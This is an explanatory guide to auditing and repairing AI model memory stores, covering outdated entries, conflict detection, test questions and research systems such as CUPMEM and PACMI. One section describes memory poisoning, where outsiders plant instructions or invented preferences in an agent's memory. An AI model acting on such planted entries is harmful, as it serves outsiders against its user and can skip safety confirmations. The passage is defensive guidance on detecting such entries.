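A memory is useful only if it changes some answers, so a difference between answers with and without it does not by itself show a fault. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of sycophancy caused by memory, notes that using a memory is not necessarily sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) applies the term "sycophancy" only to questions that call for a neutral, factual answer independent of the user's beliefs and characteristics.

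The same entry can be helpful for one request and harmful for another. Suppose the memory correctly states that a user always picks the cheapest option:

| Request | Should the entry affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| "Find me a hotel for the weekend" | Yes, unless she says this trip is special |
| "Set up backups for our customer database" | No, because the choice should depend on what the company needs |
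| "Is this cheap car seat as safe as that one?" | It shouldn't affect the verdict on safety, but it could affect which safe seats the assistant suggests |
| "Plan the office party" | Perhaps, but she may be less thrifty with her employer's money |

A memory can also be indirectly relevant. Dabas and colleagues mention a user who follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which matters for planning meals because it implies that the user is vegetarian. A filter they tested for removing irrelevant memories also removed 39% of the relevant ones in cases like this.

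A practical test is to imagine the assistant explaining its choice. Most users would accept "I looked for cheap hotels because you usually want the cheapest", but not "I chose the quick check for your catalogue because you skim novels". If an operator can't tell which entry led to a choice, or whether the user would agree with it, asking the user is safer than guessing.

### Entries that someone else planted

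Memory entries can also originate with someone other than the user or the assistant. Assistants read web pages, emails and shared documents, any of which may contain text written to influence a model. If an assistant saves such text, the application may load it as an ordinary memory weeks later, when the user is asking about something else and has forgotten the source.

Lam and colleagues call this memory poisoning. They point out that an error affects one search at a time in a system that only searches fixed documents, whereas a memory that keeps updating can carry the error forward. Dabas and colleagues cite several papers on attacks that plant malicious instructions, hidden triggers or false information in an agent's memory or in the material it retrieves, including work by Dong and others (2026) on memory injection. These are research attacks, so they show that the danger is real but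 not how often ordinary users encounter it.

An operator might first notice the same odd behaviour in several unrelated conversations, such as a recommendation the user never asked for. The stored entry responsible might be worded as an instruction to the assistant rather than a fact about the user. If the application records where entries come from, the source would be an outside document, not anything the user said.

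A check that looks only for commands would miss some planted entries. Dabas and colleagues warn that someone able to write to an agent's memory could cause unsafe actions just by inventing personal preferences. An entry such as "Doesn't like being asked to confirm things" looks harmless, and many real users would say something like it. The operator can't tell from the wording alone whether this user did, so they have to find the message the entry came from.

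An outside source doesn't prove that an entry is hostile either. A user may ask the assistant to remember the rules in her company's style guide, and the entry will then contain instructions that somebody else wrote. Her request to save the rules makes the entry legitimate, so a provenance record should include the request as well as the document.

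## Testing and repairing a memory store

Someone who suspects that an assistant is relying on outdated entries can check and repair its memory in six steps:

1. List everything that reaches the model at the start of a conversation.
2. Give every entry a date.
3. Look for entries that contradict each other, or that a later change has made doubtful.
4. Ask questions that presuppose the old facts, and note which answers are wrong.
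5. Correct the entries, or retire them so that the assistant no longer treats them as current.
6. Ask the same questions again in a new conversation.

Testing the store before repairing it makes it possible to tell whether the repair changed anything. The retest needs a new conversation because the old one may contain the correction. If "I live in Portland now" appears a few lines up, the model will probably answer correctly even if the store still lists Seattle as the user's home.

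### Listing and dating the entries

In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the memory files that loaded at launch, and `/memory` opens them, along with the folder of notes the model writes for itself. The list leaves out instruction files that load only when the model works in a particular folder. Anthropic provides a hook that logs every instruction file as it loads, including those, and gives the reason.

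Developers who use Anthropic's memory tool should check the storage itself rather than the listing the model receives. In the version Anthropic recommends, that listing goes only two levels deep and leaves out hidden files.

ChatGPT users can read the memory summary, ask ChatGPT what it remembers, and open Sources under any answer that seems to depend on memory, but they can't get a complete list of its memories.

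The `modified` date on a Claude Code note shows when the model last wrote the file, which may not be when the user last confirmed the fact. If the model corrects a spelling mistake in a two-year-old note about Seattle, the note will look new. Anthropic describes the timestamp only for the model's own writes, so anyone who edits a note by hand should also check its date.

Putting the date in the sentence is safer, as in "Lives in Seattle (she said so in March 2025)". If an entry has no date, the original chat may show when it was said. Otherwise, "date unknown" is better than today's date, because a wrong date can lead a model to use an old entry instead of a newer one.

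### Finding entries that disagree

Claude Code can do part of this work. According to Anthropic, the command `/doctor prompt-audit`, available from version 2.1.283, has the model look for advice aimed at earlier models, mentions of missing files or commands, and contradictions between files. It proposes edits but makes none until the user agrees. By default, it doesn't check the model's own notes, but a user can point it at a particular file or directory, which may be a way to include them.

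A search for opposing words misses most conflicts. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* tested such a detector, which flagged only 18.1% of the memory sets that contained a conflict. For example, "Lives in Seattle" and "Is setting up electricity for a flat in Portland" contain no opposing words. It works better to group the entries by subject, read each group in date order, and ask what else each recent change would affect.

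A doubtful entry should then be checked against the chats it came from. Liu and Zhao found that a false combination can be harder to detect when each of its parts is plausible, so it helps to split an entry with two claims before checking it.

The store may not contain enough information to settle a conflict. *MoM* (2026) tested cases in which two reports put the same object in different places, and nothing showed which report was newer or more reliable. A store that always used the last report gave one confident answer, which was right only by chance. A system that recorded both reports flagged the conflict every time. After a later check settled the conflict, that system answered 97.9% of questions correctly. Zep's Graphiti library usually chose one report as soon as the second arrived, and answered only 39.3% correctly after the same check. A personal assistant can often settle such a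 conflict by asking the user.

### Six entries after a move

Suppose a user tells her assistant on 8 June 2026, "We moved to Portland last weekend." The store has six entries about her:

| Stored entry | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Seattle | Replace | She has named the new city |
| Takes the bus from home to work | Retire | The route started at her old home, and no new route is known |
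| Works at a hospital in Seattle | Check with her | She may have changed jobs, or she may work remotely |
| Has a dentist near her home in Seattle | Check with her | Some people keep their dentist when they move |
| Has a favourite café in Seattle | Keep | It may still be her favourite, and she may visit |
| Is allergic to peanuts | Keep | Moving doesn't affect it |

The new entry could be "Has lived in Portland, Oregon, since June 2026", once she confirms that she doesn't mean Portland, Maine. The old one can become "Lived in Seattle until June 2026", so the assistant can still understand a question about her old neighbourhood.

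Retiring an entry means keeping its text but no longer giving it to the model as current. Poikarayil and colleagues, who showed how much damage one obsolete sentence can do, recommend retiring replaced facts, ranking them lower, or clearly marking them as inactive, while keeping a record of where they came from.

The assistant could settle both doubtful entries by asking, "Are you still working at the hospital and seeing your dentist in Seattle?" It should not plan around either entry until she answers.

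The right decisions depend on what she said. If she had mentioned only that she was setting up electricity for a flat in Portland, the flat could have been for her daughter. Before changing her home city, the assistant should then ask whether she has moved.

### Questions that expose the old fact

The test questions can follow the three types in STALE, the benchmark of changes that users never announce:

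| Type | Question | An answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Do I still live in Seattle?" | No, she moved to Portland |
| Presupposing the old fact | "Since I live in Seattle, which farmers' market should I go to on Saturday?" | Mentions the move, or suggests a market in Portland |
| Ordinary request | "Where can I get a key cut near home this afternoon?" | Gives shops in Portland |

Chao and colleagues wrote such questions under strict rules. The second type must not mention anything from the update, because a word such as "Portland" would give the answer away. The ordinary request must not mention the old fact or the new one, but its answer has to depend on the change. "What should I cook tonight?" fails because the answer would be the same in either city, and a request containing "near my new flat" fails because it hints at the move.

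They also asked each question separately, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. A tester can do the same by opening a new conversation for each question.

Two more questions would show whether a repair has removed too much. "What snacks should I take on a long drive?" tests whether the assistant still knows about the peanut allergy, and "Where was I living last winter?" does the same for Seattle.

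The second question in the table can also contaminate the memory, because the assistant may save "Since I live in Seattle" if the user types it into an ordinary chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this because they don't create or update memories. According to OpenAI, the user chooses before a temporary chat starts whether it can use existing memories. The test needs a personalised chat, which can use them, and the user should avoid saving it afterwards because saving turns it into a regular chat. An unpersonalised chat shows how ChatGPT answers without memory, which is useful for comparison but can't test the repair. Developers can run the questions on a copy of the store.

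One correct answer proves little, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. If the assistant passes *n* independent trials in a row, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

*highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

After five passes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%. After 20 passes it is 14%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. Few users will ask about a key 59 times, but a developer can automate the test.

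### Making the correction

ChatGPT's controls do different things, and most of them leave something behind:

| Control in ChatGPT | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the memory summary, or telling ChatGPT that something is wrong | Changes the remembered information | Old chats, files and emails |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The original source |
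| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry | Mentions in past conversations |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
| Disconnecting an app | Stops future access to the app | Past chats that used its content |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the summary shows and switches memory off | Past chats |

The user who has moved should correct her city. If she only hid Seattle, ChatGPT might still find it in an old email.

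If she never wants to see a fact again, she would have to delete every copy, including any in archived chats, which are easy to forget because they no longer appear in the main list. OpenAI warns that deletions and updates take time to spread, so if a retest fails a minute after the change, she should try again later before assuming she missed a copy.

In Claude Code, a user can edit or delete the notes as ordinary text files. A user who deletes a topic file should also remove its line from MEMORY.md, the index that loads in every session. If that line contains "Lives in Seattle", those words will keep loading after the file is gone.

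In the developers' memory tool, the `str_replace` command can change the city, and `rename` can take a whole file out of use without deleting it. A developer could move old files to a hidden folder such as `/memories/.archive`. The recommended directory listing leaves out hidden items, so the model wouldn't normally see these files, but an auditor could still read them.

### CUPMEM: deciding when new information arrives

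Auditing by hand is practical for one user or one project, but a company with a million users needs software to make the same decisions. Most of the research systems make these decisions when the assistant saves new information.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM alongside STALE. It sorts what it knows about a user into ten areas, such as health, work and transport, and divides these into 33 slots. Some slots, such as the user's home city, normally hold one current value, while others can hold several. After each conversation, CUPMEM works in three stages:

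1. A model extracts anything that might change the user's current situation and updates the matching slot.
2. The system gathers older entries that the change could affect. It looks in the same area, in areas that common sense connects to it, and in a limited sample of everything else.
3. A model gives each of these entries one of four verdicts: keep, stale, replace or unknown.

For the user who moved, the second stage should find the bus route, even though her message didn't mention transport. Her job at the hospital is best marked "unknown", so that the assistant stops relying on the old value despite having no new one. Stale entries stay in an archive.

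When the user asks a question, CUPMEM works out what the question assumes and checks those assumptions against the verdicts. The model that writes the answer receives only information it can treat as current according to the verdicts.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. On questions that presupposed an old fact, the score rose from zero to 78% when the change concerned the same attribute and to 75% when it concerned a related one. Scores on ordinary requests rose much less, to 32% and 43% respectively, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on them with no memory system. An ordinary request contains no false assumption for CUPMEM to detect, so the model still has to connect the request to the changed fact. The grader also failed answers that were too vague, so some of the failed answers may have been unhelpful rather than wrong.

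The small model may explain part of this weakness. *TRACE* (2026) ran CUPMEM with a Qwen model on a sample of the scenarios in which one attribute affects another. CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall and 75% on ordinary requests, compared with 43% in the original test. The sample was small, but a better model seems to use the same verdicts much more effectively.

Three reservations remain:

- **Price:** CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Each scenario has 50 conversations, so this is less than a cent per conversation, but it is still 18 times as much.
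- **Fixed slots:** The system can only track what its designers thought of, and Chao and colleagues describe it as a targeted prototype.
- **Unchanged facts:** STALE doesn't test how often CUPMEM would retire an entry that was still true.

It is also unclear whether CUPMEM used markers showing which conversations contained a conflict, which real chats don't have. Chao and colleagues say only that each memory framework took in the dialogue history. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) ran the released code on medical conversations that lacked these markers, so it had the code process the whole history.

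The model that makes these decisions matters in simpler systems too. When Murshed let GLM-4.6 decide the updates in Mem0, the text retrieved for a question contradicted itself 2.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. A company that uses a cheap model to write memories may therefore end up with an assistant that retrieves more contradictory information.

### PACMI: following what depends on what

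CUPMEM has to infer which entries a change affects. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that records the connections between entries. For example, an entry that a user lives in Sydney might support an assumption about her commute, which the assistant used to recommend a gym. If she moves to San Francisco, the system marks the home entry as superseded, the commute as needing verification and the gym recommendation as historical only. Unconnected entries stay active, even if they are about Sydney and closely resemble the old entry.

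Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 cases, each with six stored memories, one new fact and three questions. It answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly. The best alternative, modelled on a system called A-MEM, scored 90%, and one modelled on CUPMEM scored 80%. The CUPMEM version left out the search for affected entries, so its score is weak evidence of how well CUPMEM itself would perform.

The result is weaker evidence for tracking dependencies than it appears, because most of the benefit came from a separate step in which PACMI checks, before answering, whether the question assumes something outdated. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions with a false assumption rose from 3 to 50. Without dependency tracking, errors across all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance (*p* = 0.057).

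The test also gave tracking little chance to help. Each case had only six memories and the prompt had room for five, so it nearly always included the new fact anyway. Tracking might matter more in a store with thousands of entries. But Wang and colleagues supplied the connections by hand and didn't try to work them out from conversations, as a real assistant would have to.

The check on each question also adds model calls. PACMI made 400 extra calls in the test, compared with 100 for the other systems that update their memory. An application could reduce this number by running the check only when the search returns a retired or doubtful entry.

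The same experiment gives a good reason to archive old entries. In one version, a model rewrote entries in place, which erased the old values, and the system answered 42% of questions about the past correctly. Most of the other versions scored 100%.

### Letting the newest entry win

A simpler approach is to leave the store unchanged and have the assistant use the newer entry when it reads two that conflict. This works well for simple updates. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for such a rule on a MemoryAgentBench test, compared with 58.3% for a store that only adds entries. But that benchmark defines the latest statement as correct, which favors the rule.

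Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, looked at why the rule helps. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten search results in each condition and tested four lengths of history:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
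| The model lists the matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The results in the table seem to contradict the title of the paper's first version, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (June 2026). Using code instead of the model to pick the newest fact added only two points on average, and nothing with the longest history. Most of the improvement came from having the model list the relevant facts before choosing, although the direct method also used a more random setting, which may have lowered its score.

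The method didn't help with more natural conversations. On 45 LongMemEval questions about updated facts, it got 26 right, compared with 29 for answering directly. Of the five questions that only answering directly got right, one was about the previous value, one required information from several dates, and three were yes-or-no questions that the method answered with a fact instead.

The example of the move shows other ways the rule can fail:

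| What happens | What "newest wins" does |
|---|---|
| She says, "I'm in Denver this week" | May replace her home city with Denver |
| After the move, the assistant reads a delivery email with her old address | May put her back in Seattle |
| She mentions that she is also allergic to shellfish | May drop the peanut allergy, if the store allows one value |
| She asks where she lived last winter | Answers Portland |
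| She moves and doesn't mention her commute | Leaves the bus route alone, because no newer entry competes with it |

The email shows why, as *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) points out, a later statement from a weaker source should not override an earlier one from a stronger source. A developer can rank the sources, for example by letting only the user's own words replace something she said. *MemTxn* (2026), which uses a newest-wins rule, notes more generally that such a rule orders statements but doesn't establish which one is true.

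An assistant can also check its answer after drafting it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a method that revises the draft to account for what has changed. The method raised the score on STALE from 68.6% to 73.6%, mainly on ordinary requests, where CUPMEM is weakest. It made no difference on a harder set of questions.

### The cost of retiring a true entry

Every automatic method sometimes retires the wrong entry. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the damage by giving GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a larger Claude Sonnet model stored facts with labels such as "current" and "superseded", and deliberately making some of the labels wrong.

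Leaving out facts labeled outdated raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points when every label was right, but lowered it by about 18 points when about half the labels were wrong. It broke even when between 67% and 76% of the labels were right, depending on the model. Vinayaka warns against using these figures as a general threshold, because the kind of error matters more than the number of errors.

Vinayaka introduced the two kinds of error separately with Claude Haiku. At an error rate of 20%, filtering still improved accuracy by 18.0 points when the errors only kept old facts in. When they only removed current facts, the improvement was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. If an outdated entry remains, the model has to choose between two cities, but if the only entry about Portland is missing, it has no way to find the right answer.

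Keeping everything and adding labels can also hurt performance. When about 39% of the labels were wrong, GPT-4o-mini did 11.8 points worse with labelled facts than with the same facts unlabelled. A system that isn't sure whether an entry is outdated should therefore leave it unlabelled or ask the user.

To decide whether to filter at all, Vinayaka also tried comparing filtering with keeping everything on half the questions at each level of label errors, then using the better method for the other half. This simple approach scored 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always filtering and 56.9% for never filtering. The gain over always filtering is small, but the comparison correctly switched filtering off when the labels were poor.

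Before turning on automatic retirement, a developer can run the same comparison on about a hundred questions with known answers. The sample should include plenty of facts that haven't changed, because a test with only moves and new jobs wouldn't show whether the system also retires entries that are still true, such as a peanut allergy.
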